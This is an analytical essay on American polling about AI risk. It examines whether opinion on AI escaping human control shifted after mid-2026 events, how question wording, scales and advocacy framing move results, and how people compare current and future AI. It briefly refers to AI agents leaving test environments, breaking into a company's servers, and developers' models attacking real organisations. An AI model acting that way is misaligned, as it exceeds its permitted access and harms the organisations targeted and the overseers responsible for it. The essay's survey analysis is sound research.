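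*AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (The Star, 2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation. This result isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because civilisation could collapse with humankind still alive, and the question may have differed in other ways. Still, about six in ten Americans agreed with a statement of this kind in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Most Americans already thought AI might be a mortal danger within six months of ChatGPT's release, and these polls give little sign that the share has grown much since then.

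| Repeated question | Results | About loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life, Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | No |
| More harm than good, Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | No |
| Extremely or very worried about AI, Fox News | 56% (2023), 63% (December 2025) | No |
| More risks than benefits, UK, King's College London | 48% (October 2023), 52% (June 2026) | No |
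| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, CNA | "Roughly the same" (August 2025), 62% (October 2026) | Yes, jointly with extinction |

### Did the July 2026 incidents move opinion?

By September, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten human survival, but on the one question that covered both control and extinction in 2025 and in 2026, the share was no smaller before July. That was the month AI agents broke into a company's servers. Two of the leading developers also admitted that their models had attacked real organisations. The September majority would be evidence that these events changed opinion only if a smaller share had held that view before July.

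Comparing polls that asked different questions can make opinion seem to have shifted sharply. In early June, 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought that extinction was likely. In mid-September, 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk of it. These figures don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer, because a person who puts the risk at one in ten might answer "not likely" to Jain's pollster and "moderate" to Politico's.

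Quinnipiac's March release reports nothing comparable to its September question on human survival, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 73%. Quinnipiac introduced the September result by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. News events affect what pollsters ask as well as how people answer, so a sudden increase in alarming results can partly reflect new questions about alarming things.

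The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to harm their daily lives fell 2 points between March and September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between them is about 3.3 × √2, or 4.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with a true change anywhere from a drop of almost 7 points to a rise of almost 3. This is fairly good evidence against a large net increase over that period, since a jump like the one between April 2025 and March 2026 would have shown up.

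It is much weaker evidence about whether people believe AI can escape human control. Someone could read about the Hugging Face break-in, decide for the first time that AI systems can escape control, and still think that the AI on her phone does her more good than harm. People who had already answered "more harm" in March may have become more convinced by September, but a question with two options can't measure that. Two readings six months apart also don't show what happened between them. Opinion might have improved until June and then fallen back, or jumped in August and settled by late September.

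The Reuters/Ipsos control question is better suited to the purpose, and it too was roughly flat. The October sample included more than 3,500 voters, so a rise of much more than about 3 points would probably have been visible if the earlier sample of voters was similar in size and quality. Between the same two polls, the share of voters who opposed letting the US government use AI to determine military targets rose from 49% to 57%, which shows that the surveys could detect a change in opinion. But the polls were 14 months apart, long enough for a fall and a recovery to cancel out.

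In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. This was up from 36% in August and was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. A 3-point rise between samples of this size could easily be chance. The August and September polls also don't provide a before-and-after test of the incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed theirs by the end of July. If the rise was real, something that happened between the two polls is a more likely cause.

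Warnings from within the AI industry could have raised public concern even if no AI agent had left its test environment over the summer. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Politico's pollster began interviewing the next day. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a week later, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight.

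Some of the warnings may have been a response to the incidents. If the break-in led executives to speak out and their words then alarmed the public, the break-in affected opinion indirectly. An analyst who subtracted the influence of the warnings would therefore also remove part of the break-in's effect.

Job fears were rising as well. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, published on 10 June, in which 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans had this fear. By October, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. People who fear losing their jobs may well give gloomier answers to every question about AI, including those about control.

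The campaign for the 3 November midterm elections may also have influenced opinion. Candidates in both parties were calling for a pause in the construction of data centres, and President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI while his opponents attacked him for it. Campaigns give people new reasons to have an opinion and show them which opinion their own side holds. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July, an example of how quickly a concrete political issue can shift views without any rogue AI involved. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, well within the margin of error.

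The Annenberg survey is also the best baseline for judging what came next, because its summer interviews ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion with its own tests. It largely re-interviewed the same people, 1,241 of whom took part in both waves. It can therefore show how many individuals changed their minds, which two separate samples cannot. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers about AI's future impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Many people had changed their answers, some in each direction, even though the total hardly moved. Some of these changes probably came from people without a settled view.

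An autumn wave of this panel would allow a proper before-and-after comparison, but it still couldn't separate the effect of the incidents from the effects of the warnings, the campaign and worries about jobs. To do that, researchers need to compare people who encountered the news with otherwise similar people who didn't. If a survey is already in progress when a story breaks, they can compare respondents from the day before with those from the day after, before other events have had time to interfere. The Annenberg interviews ended just too early for this. Researchers could also run an experiment in which a random half of the respondents read an account of the break-in before answering. This would isolate the effect of reading the account, but not the effect of weeks of headlines and conversations.

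Without a study of that kind, the best estimate is that the July incidents caused no large, lasting increase in the share of Americans who think AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. There could have been a small increase, or a larger one that faded before October. Most of the measured growth in negative views of AI that can be dated came before July. The incidents may have had more effect on how firmly people hold the belief, or on how much they want governments to act on it. But none of the repeated questions measures how firmly people hold it, and most of the autumn results on regulation have no results from just before the summer to compare with.

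## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to choose, from a list, up to three causes of human extinction they considered most likely. Sixteen percent chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", fewer than chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) or an asteroid (22%).

In that poll, few Americans seemed to see AI as a mortal danger. But at the end of June, YouGov (2025) had asked a similar sample how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, in a survey that finished ten days before YouGov's list went out. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks,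 so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

### Ranking, rating and choosing

Asking people to pick the three dangers most likely to cause human extinction shows how they rank AI against other dangers, but not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity, climate change 20%, a pandemic 15% and AI 10% would leave AI out of her three, even though she is very worried about it. AI would be among the three picked by someone who gives each of these dangers less than a one-in-a-million chance but thinks AI is slightly more likely than the others.

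The limit of three picks explains less than it might seem to, because many respondents picked fewer than three causes and still left out AI. The percentages on YouGov's list add up to 208, and 10% of respondents said they didn't know, so the rest picked an average of about 2.3 causes each.

People who tick boxes on a list may also miss items they would accept if asked about each one separately. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, describe a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. One group had to tick the technologies that use robotics, and only 68% ticked industrial robots. Zhang and Dafoe found that inattentive respondents, judged by how long they took over the survey, were more likely to leave boxes empty.

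A rating question asks about each danger separately, so respondents don't have to compare AI with other threats. Its weakness is that some people will express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of extinction, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI. But 25% were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. Only 2% picked aliens from the August 2025 list.

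YouGov first asked people how concerned they were about human extinction, without naming any causes, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked the same people about specific causes, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Taken literally, these answers make little sense together, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried that humanity will end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific scenario seems more probable than a general one that includes it.

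In the 2023 poll, almost half of respondents were concerned about AI, but it ranked fifth of the nine dangers, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Many people who worried about AI would therefore still leave it out of their top three, which explains most of the puzzle.

Comparisons between polls from different dates are rough, because opinion changes as well as wording. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in almost the same words each time, and found 46% concerned in April 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* gives YouGov's figure for the end of 2024 as 36%.

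In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival. The same poll asked which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose people and 33% chose AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

At least 40% of respondents (73 minus 33) were therefore concerned about AI and human survival but did not choose autonomous agents. These answers are consistent, because someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can be very concerned about human survival and still choose misuse. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. More people did put misuse first, but the figures don't measure how much more it worried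 them than autonomous agents did.

Answers to forced-choice questions also depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research group that favours stronger oversight of AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, shows that both questions described the ban in almost identical terms.

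### Preambles, statements and answer options

A poll's preamble can introduce the scenario that the poll then asks about. In an older British poll, the IT company SQS reminded 2,000 adults of films and television series in which intelligent robots "malfunction and kill humans", then asked how far away they felt that technology was. According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, 45% considered such a future likely and 17% very likely. The headline was that 62% of Britons believe killer robots will become reality.

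Respondents had just read a preamble about killer robots in films. To find out how much this affected their answers, SQS would have needed a second group whose preamble didn't mention films. The question was also about how far off the technology was, while the answers were about likelihood, so some people may have meant only that intelligent robots are coming.

Agree/disagree statements can overstate support because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which is called acquiescence. In June 2026 Verasight put nine statements about AI to 1,690 people, and the results suggest that this tendency has limits. While 60% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, only 41% agreed that it was having a positive impact on society. On the statement closest to loss of control, "I worry about losing control over decisions that affect my life", 48% agreed. If most people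 agreed with everything, most would have agreed with all three. Acquiescence could still have shifted the results by a few points. To measure that, Verasight would have to give a random half of the sample the opposite statements.

The two sides of each Verasight statement add up to about 100%, so nobody appears as undecided. In an older comparison, undecided answers made Americans look slightly less cautious than Europeans, although people with an opinion agreed at about the same rate. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots require careful management, compared with 88% of people in the European Union in a 2017 survey. But 12% of Americans answered "don't know", compared with 5% of Europeans. Among people with an opinion, about 93% agreed in both places.

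Words such as "somewhat" and "moderate" are also a problem because respondents must decide for themselves how much worry each word means. Pollsters usually add the mildest worried answer to the stronger ones, so the headline figure depends on how many people choose it.

| Question | Headline figure | Without the mildest worried answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing the end of the human race, YouGov, June 2025 | 43% | 16% |
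| AI dominating humans, Verasight, July–August 2025 | 69% | 41% |
| Risk that AI could destroy humanity, Politico, September 2026 | 63% | 37% |
| Future AI threatening human survival, Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% | 38% |

None of the four questions has a majority in the last column, so each headline figure includes many people who may be only slightly worried.

Verasight's 2025 scale may have pushed its figure up further. It offered three levels of concern but only one unconcerned answer, plus an option for people unfamiliar with the topic. Someone who was only slightly concerned had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not at all concerned". Quinnipiac's scale had two options on each side. The outcome a question describes also matters, because AI could dominate people without killing them all.

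Asking for probabilities avoids vague words, but the answer scale may also affect the results. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to estimate how likely 15 global risks were to occur within ten years, defining a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The average answers ranged from 45% for harmful consequences of AI to 69% for natural disasters. Taken at face value, they imply that about eight of the 15 risks would occur within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have gravitated towards the middle of the answer scale, 40–60%. AI's joint-last ranking for likelihood is informative, but the 45% figure is not much use as a forecast.

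### Testing the wording

Most of the comparisons above involve questions that differ in several ways at once. Split-ballot experiments avoid this problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollster asks 1,000 people about AI escaping human control. A random half see a statement that it could happen, and 60% agree. The other half see "How likely is it?", and 52% choose one of the "likely" answers. The difference is 8 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

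√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/500) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from roughly 2 to 14 points. The wording probably made some difference, then, but the pollster can't tell whether it was trivial or large. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take more than 2,000 people for each version.

YouGov's April 2023 poll tested the effect of wording in a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. A random third of respondents saw only the question, and 57% supported a pause. Another third first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% supported it. The rest read both that statement and the critics' reply, and 60% supported it.

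YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But if each version went to about 333 people, the 4-point difference between the first two has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The technology leaders' warning could then have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it slightly.

Timing may have mattered more than wording. Earlier that month, shortly after the technology leaders published their open letter, YouGov asked a much larger sample the same version of the question, and 69% supported a pause. Within about ten days, support was 61%. That 8-point drop is too large to plausibly be chance, although the second sample contained only citizens and the surrounding questions had changed.

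This pair of polls also provides some evidence on question order. In the earlier one, respondents answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the pause before the one about AI ending the human race. In the later one, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about the pause after the extinction questions, and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. Both polls found 46% concerned. This suggests that order made little difference, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Outsiders can't check the August 2025 ranking for order effects, because YouGov left 66 of that survey's questions out of the published results.

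The order of answer options can also affect responses. For a June 2026 question about AI and jobs, Pew Research Center (2026) rotated "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" so that neither always came first, and kept "not sure" as an option. Rotation divides the advantage of coming first between the two answers but doesn't remove it.

Zhang and Dafoe tested whether it matters if a pollster says "AI" or "robots". They randomly assigned each respondent a statement that "AI", "robots", or "AI and robots" require careful management. According to their appendix, the average answers differed by less than a tenth of a point on the answer scale, which could easily be chance (p = 0.146). But the statement was mild and only 6% of respondents disagreed with it, which left little room for the term to make a difference.

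In another of their experiments, the term clearly did matter. Each respondent saw one of four terms, "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and ticked which of ten applications used it. The answers differed significantly by term for nine of the ten. Among those who saw "artificial intelligence", 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri, but most did not tick Google Search or Google Translate. So people think of different machines depending on the term, even if they want all of them managed carefully. YouGov's extinction list had a single option for "Robots / artificial intelligence", and some of the 16% who ticked it may have been picturing robot soldiers.

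Asking about a more powerful kind of AI can also change the answers. In the 2018 survey, 41% supported developing AI but 31% supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The same people answered both questions instead of being split between them, so they may have been reacting to the contrast. The effect of the word "superintelligence" is also hard to isolate, because pollsters who use it usually have to explain it, and the explanation can affect the answer as much as the word does.

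Zhang and Dafoe asked different groups about job creation and job loss with no time frame or with one of 10, 20 or 50 years, and found that the time frame had no detectable effect. About a quarter of each group said they didn't know. In YouGov's 2023 poll, by contrast, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. People may think differently about jobs and extinction, and a thousand years is much longer than fifty. YouGov also seems to have asked everyone about all the periods, which makes it obvious that the period matters, whereas someone who sees only "in the next 20 years" can easily skim past it.

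None of these experiments varied the wording of a question about AI escaping control or acting against its developers. Judging by the evidence on related subjects, changing a few words shifts answers by a few points at most, while changing the question's format or the alternatives offered can shift them by tens of points.

### Polls from groups with a position

Some of the highest figures on AI and control come from organisations that want tighter rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 84% agreed with a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed.

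Like the Reuters/Ipsos question, the statement combines two things, here a claim about danger and a request for action. A voter who doubts that AI could ever escape control could still agree because they see no harm in Congress looking into it. The poll's other two statements about control are only about policy. In response to these, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

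The position of the statements may have helped, because respondents had already answered six questions about government oversight of AI, two of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

Research by Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, suggests that support for AI safety policies is a poor measure of what people believe about AI's risks. People supported six such policies, including a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

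The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the poll's framing as balanced, with most policy options set against their strongest objection. Several questions do present supporters' and critics' arguments side by side, but the question with the most lopsided result (78% for mandatory safeguards, 8% for no regulation) does not. Its safeguards option mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from "evading human control", while its no-regulation option mentions no benefit, such as faster innovation.

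The institute also reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and takes this as a sign that most voters support oversight however the question is worded. That is only partly convincing, because the eight questions were about different policies. The difference between 59% for national security testing and 78% for mandatory standards may reflect a preference for standards over testing rather than an effect of wording.

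The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme risks, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its paper *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or opposed it altogether. The quoted phrase implies that nobody has yet shown superhuman AI to be safe, which makes it hard to argue for building it.

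Respondents had first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Such descriptions make the answers easier to interpret, because everyone has roughly the same thing in mind, but they also introduce a kind of AI that many respondents may never have thought about. In the same survey, two-thirds considered advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects companies to use proper safeguards could agree without being worried.

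Organizations other than these groups also use loaded statements in their polls. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked Americans about a sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, which called for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence presupposes that this risk exists. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Polls with identical wording can evidently differ by 11 points because of the sample, the date, the answer options or the surrounding questions.

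The best defence of the advocacy polls is that pollsters with no stake in the outcome also find majorities. Quinnipiac found that 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 52% that Pew Research Center found in the same month with a different question. In 2023 the institute also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. These results suggest that the institute's volunteers were not unusual, but they can't show whether the wording affected the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

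The defence is convincing for regulation but less so for beliefs. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in support of its own findings, but only 37% of respondents in that poll were concerned about AI ending the human race. The advocacy polls are decent evidence that most Americans want companies and governments to keep AI under control, but they don't reliably show how many expect it to escape.

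### Settled beliefs or answers made up on the spot?

A pollster who asks about AI escaping human control will get answers even from people who have never thought about it. Open-ended questions help identify people who already had the idea. In March and April 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) had 1,087 American adults say aloud how they felt about AI. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few people said that even AI's builders don't seem to feel in control.

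The Existential Risk Observatory asks a more pointed open question. In each survey, about 300 Americans list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and the Observatory counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The overall rise is much larger than chance would explain, but the paper's author considers the method rough because some participants answered carelessly or contradicted themselves.

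These lists are still a kind of ranking, so they leave out anyone who would have put AI fourth. Even so, 24% is far below the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI and human survival. Many of the 73% probably found the idea reasonable when an interviewer raised it but would not have raised it themselves.

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people at the Harvard book talk mentioned earlier, used a confidence scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". Before the talk, only 17% of the 89 people who completed both surveys were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk from AI, even though they had chosen to attend. About an hour later, 39% of the 89 gave a different estimate. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments changed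 their answer, compared with two of the ten self-described experts. The study had no comparison group that skipped the talk, so some people might have answered differently the second time even without it.

Asking the same people again after a longer gap is a better test of whether they keep their views. The Annenberg panel's spring and summer answers suggest that people's general views of AI are moderately stable. The national share who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, but a steady total doesn't show whether individuals changed their minds.

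Surveys can also ask for reasons. After its first survey on the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample and asked people why they agreed or disagreed. Someone who can give a reason is more likely to have had a view beforehand, although people can invent reasons on the spot.

General unease about AI has shown up at similar levels for years and under different wordings. Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, the magazine behind Jain's poll on extinction, was therefore probably too sweeping when she said of public opinion on AI that "nothing is stable or stagnant". Her description is a much better fit for the more specific belief that AI could escape control. A minority seem to hold that belief firmly enough to bring it up themselves, and a larger group accept it when asked.

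Dreksler and colleagues say that researchers in this field don't make enough use of validated measures, meaning questions already tested for reliability. A basic test for the belief that AI could escape control would be to ask the same people twice, a few months apart, once with a statement and once with a likelihood scale. The share who expressed the belief both times would be a better estimate of the share of firm believers than any single poll result.

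## Do people distinguish today's AI from future AI?

People who tell a pollster that AI could escape human control may be thinking of today's chatbots or of future AI. In the main polls on control, pollsters don't ask when people might lose it, so the best clues are what people think AI can do now and what they expect of it later.

Most Americans with a view expect AI to become more intelligent than people but don't think it has yet. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult US citizens, conducted from 31 March to 2 April, 44% said AI was very or somewhat likely to become more intelligent than people eventually, 10% said it already was, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% were not sure.

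More people say AI already outthinks humans when the comparison is easier. According to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33% of 1,110 adult citizens said in July 2026 that AI can already think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Some 30% said AI thinks better than the average college professor, and 52% said it thinks better than Donald Trump. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rank AI above Trump, so some of these answers probably reflect opinions of Trump more than of AI.

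### What people think AI can do now

The spring survey also asked how AI now compares with professionals at 22 tasks, with each respondent rating a random 15. Translation ranked highest, with 47% rating AI better than professionals, followed by creating software (34%) and predicting the weather (33%). Stand-up comedy ranked lowest at 8%, below therapy, judging court cases and making complex ethical decisions, each at 10%. Majorities rated AI worse than professionals at ethical decisions (58%), therapy (55%) and driving (54%).

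People see AI's limits more in judgement, care, humour and physical skill than in technical work. These views changed a little between 2023 and 2026. Gallup found that the share who say AI drives worse than people fell by 7 points over that period, and the share who say it gives worse medical advice fell by 5. Most of that movement went to "about as well" rather than "better".

None of YouGov's 22 tasks covers the abilities an AI would most need to escape, such as breaking into a server or copying itself to another computer. The closest is software, where 54% thought AI was at least as good as professionals.

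Most people believe they understand AI reasonably well. In mid-August 2025, 62% of respondents told YouGov (2025) that they understood what AI is "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 55% said the same about the issues surrounding it. Only 16% chose "a great deal" for the first question. Confidence fell with age, from 80% of adults under 30 to 48% of those aged 65 and over. In 2026, 70% of Americans told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% two years earlier.

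Self-ratings like these measure people's confidence, which may have little to do with what they know. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. The other half must judge chatbots from news, films and what friends tell them. Even daily users may have little idea of what an AI agent can do over several hours with a command line, because they don't see this when a chatbot answers their questions.

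### Ten years from now

YouGov's spring survey then asked how AI would compare with professionals on the same tasks a decade from now. Averaged over the 22 tasks, the share rating AI better than professionals was only slightly higher, at 23% compared with 19% for today's AI.

The table compares some of these results with two earlier YouGov surveys. Each figure is the percentage of respondents who rated AI better than professionals, and a dash means YouGov published no figure for that task.

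| Task | In a decade, June 2023 | Now, August 2025 | In a decade, August 2025 | Now, spring 2026 | In a decade, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55 | 42 | 57 | 47 | 45 |
| Creating software | 43 | 29 | 44 | 34 | 37 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | – | 20 | 32 | 22 | 31 |
| Driving cars | – | 16 | 23 | 14 | 22 |
| Performing surgery | – | – | 25 | 14 | 21 |
| Conducting therapy | 16 | 11 | 16 | 10 | 14 |
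| Making complex ethical decisions | 16 | – | 13 | 10 | 13 |

Taken at face value, the spring figures suggest that people predict what AI will be able to do by starting from their view of today's AI and raising it slightly. Most of the tasks ranked highest for AI now are also ranked highest for AI in ten years, and stand-up comedy is last in both rankings. The biggest rises are for diagnosis, driving, surgery and weather forecasting. Perhaps people have heard that companies are working on these and assume that the work will succeed.

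Counting only the "better" answers hides some expected progress. The share who rated AI worse than people at driving fell from 54% now to 41% in a decade, and some of those people moved only as far as "about equal". Translation has no hidden progress of this kind, since 19% rated AI worse now and 20% rated it worse in a decade. It would be odd if people really expected AI to spend ten years getting no better at translation. (About 750 people rated each task, so a change of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.)

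One alternative explanation is satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with as little effort as possible. Respondents who have just rated 15 tasks may repeat their answers when they see the same scale again. If many people did this, the difference between their ratings of current and future AI would shrink even if they expected a lot of progress.

An earlier survey offers a rough test because it seems to have asked the questions in the opposite order. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,122 adult citizens from 8 to 11 August 2025 and asked about the next decade before asking about now, if the numbering of the published results follows the questionnaire. Across the ten tasks rated for both periods in both surveys, the average rise from now to a decade ahead was about 10 points in August 2025 and less than 4 points in spring 2026. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference, because respondents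 rated about 30 items in each survey.

The gap narrowed mostly because expectations fell. On those ten tasks, ratings of current ability rose by 2 points on average between the two surveys, while ratings of future ability fell by 4. For translation, the share expecting AI to be better than people in a decade fell from 57% to 45%, a drop too large to be chance. In June 2023, when YouGov reported ratings only for a decade ahead, the figure was 55%. Expectations were therefore higher in the two surveys where people hadn't just rated current AI than in the one where they had.

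The order of the questions is a more likely cause than declining faith in AI's progress. Americans did become more negative about AI in general over those eight months, but they rated current AI slightly higher. The 2025 figures aren't necessarily the true ones, because people who have just said how good AI will be in ten years may rate today's AI lower to show that they expect progress. Nor can people repeating their first answer fully explain the change, since the expected rise for driving was about as large in 2026 as in 2025, while the rise for translation disappeared. Someone who has just said that AI already beats professional translators may see no room on the scale for further improvement.

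The "not sure" answers are another reason for caution. In the spring survey, the share who weren't sure ranged from 13% to 25% for AI's abilities now and from 16% to 23% for a decade ahead, averaging about 20% in both cases. People should be less sure about 2036 than about the present, so the similar averages suggest that many of the unsure have no clear picture of AI to extrapolate from. But even without them, the answers don't show that people expect AI to improve. Among people who gave a rating, 55% thought AI was better at translation now and 54% expected it to be better in a decade.

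### Dates for general AI and superintelligence

People can appear to expect very fast progress when a survey asks for dates instead of ratings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey from May to July 2023 that asked 1,099 American adults to guess how many years it would take for three kinds of AI to arrive. The median answer was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

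These medians exclude everyone who said "never", so they are earlier than the median for the whole sample. If one respondent in ten said "never", for example, the whole-sample median would be about 56% of the way through the remaining guesses, ordered from earliest to latest.

The dates are also hard to reconcile. Specialists often use "general AI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, but respondents expected them three years apart. Respondents also expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI, although a machine must presumably match people before it far surpasses them. The survey defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" but not these three terms, so many people may have been guessing at their meanings as well as the dates.

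The question had no "not sure" option, so people who were unsure couldn't say so. The same research project asked similar questions about AI that can have feelings such as happiness and suffering, and the answers show how much that option can matter. When asked how many years away such AI was, 10% said it would never exist. When asked whether it could ever exist, with "not sure" as an option, 24% said no and 38% were not sure.

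The public's median forecast put the arrival of general AI in mid-2025. There is still no agreement that it has arrived, and the researchers have not published a newer median. They designed the 2023 survey that included these questions as a one-off, separate from the main survey that they repeat. The researchers again asked about AI with feelings in the next main survey, from November and December 2024, this time in two samples. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of the nationally representative sample believed that such AI already existed and 35% that it was possible, compared with 11% and 41% of the sample from the online recruitment platform Prolific.

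The Prolific respondents thus distinguished more sharply than the representative sample between current AI and AI that might exist one day. More of them had also had a conversation with an AI (64%, compared with 29% of the representative sample). This experience may help people make the distinction, but the Prolific respondents were also more educated and more liberal, and the researchers could not attribute the differences between the samples to any particular characteristic.

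In a more recent forecast, the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes answers that members of the public gave between 20 April and 11 May. The survey asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

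Yet the same group expected rapid progress in the short term. When the survey opened, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, a doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, going from three hours to eight would take about another year (log₂(8/3), or about 1.4, doublings), until around the end of 2027. Progress would have to slow drastically for models not to reach eight hours until 2037.

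People probably answered the two questions separately, although some may well expect such a slowdown. For the first question they could add a bit to the current figure, whereas for the second they had to think of a year. The two medians may also belong to different people. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result that already exceeded the short-term forecast, three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

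The public's view of AI's importance hardly changed either. The institute asks people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among members of the public who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.18 to 7.25.

### Doubting AI's competence and fearing its power

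Many Americans think AI does poor work, and many fear it could do terrible harm. In YouGov's spring survey, 58% said AI was worse than people at making complex ethical decisions, 45% were very or somewhat concerned that it would cause the end of the human race, and 80% were concerned that it would reduce human oversight of decisions.

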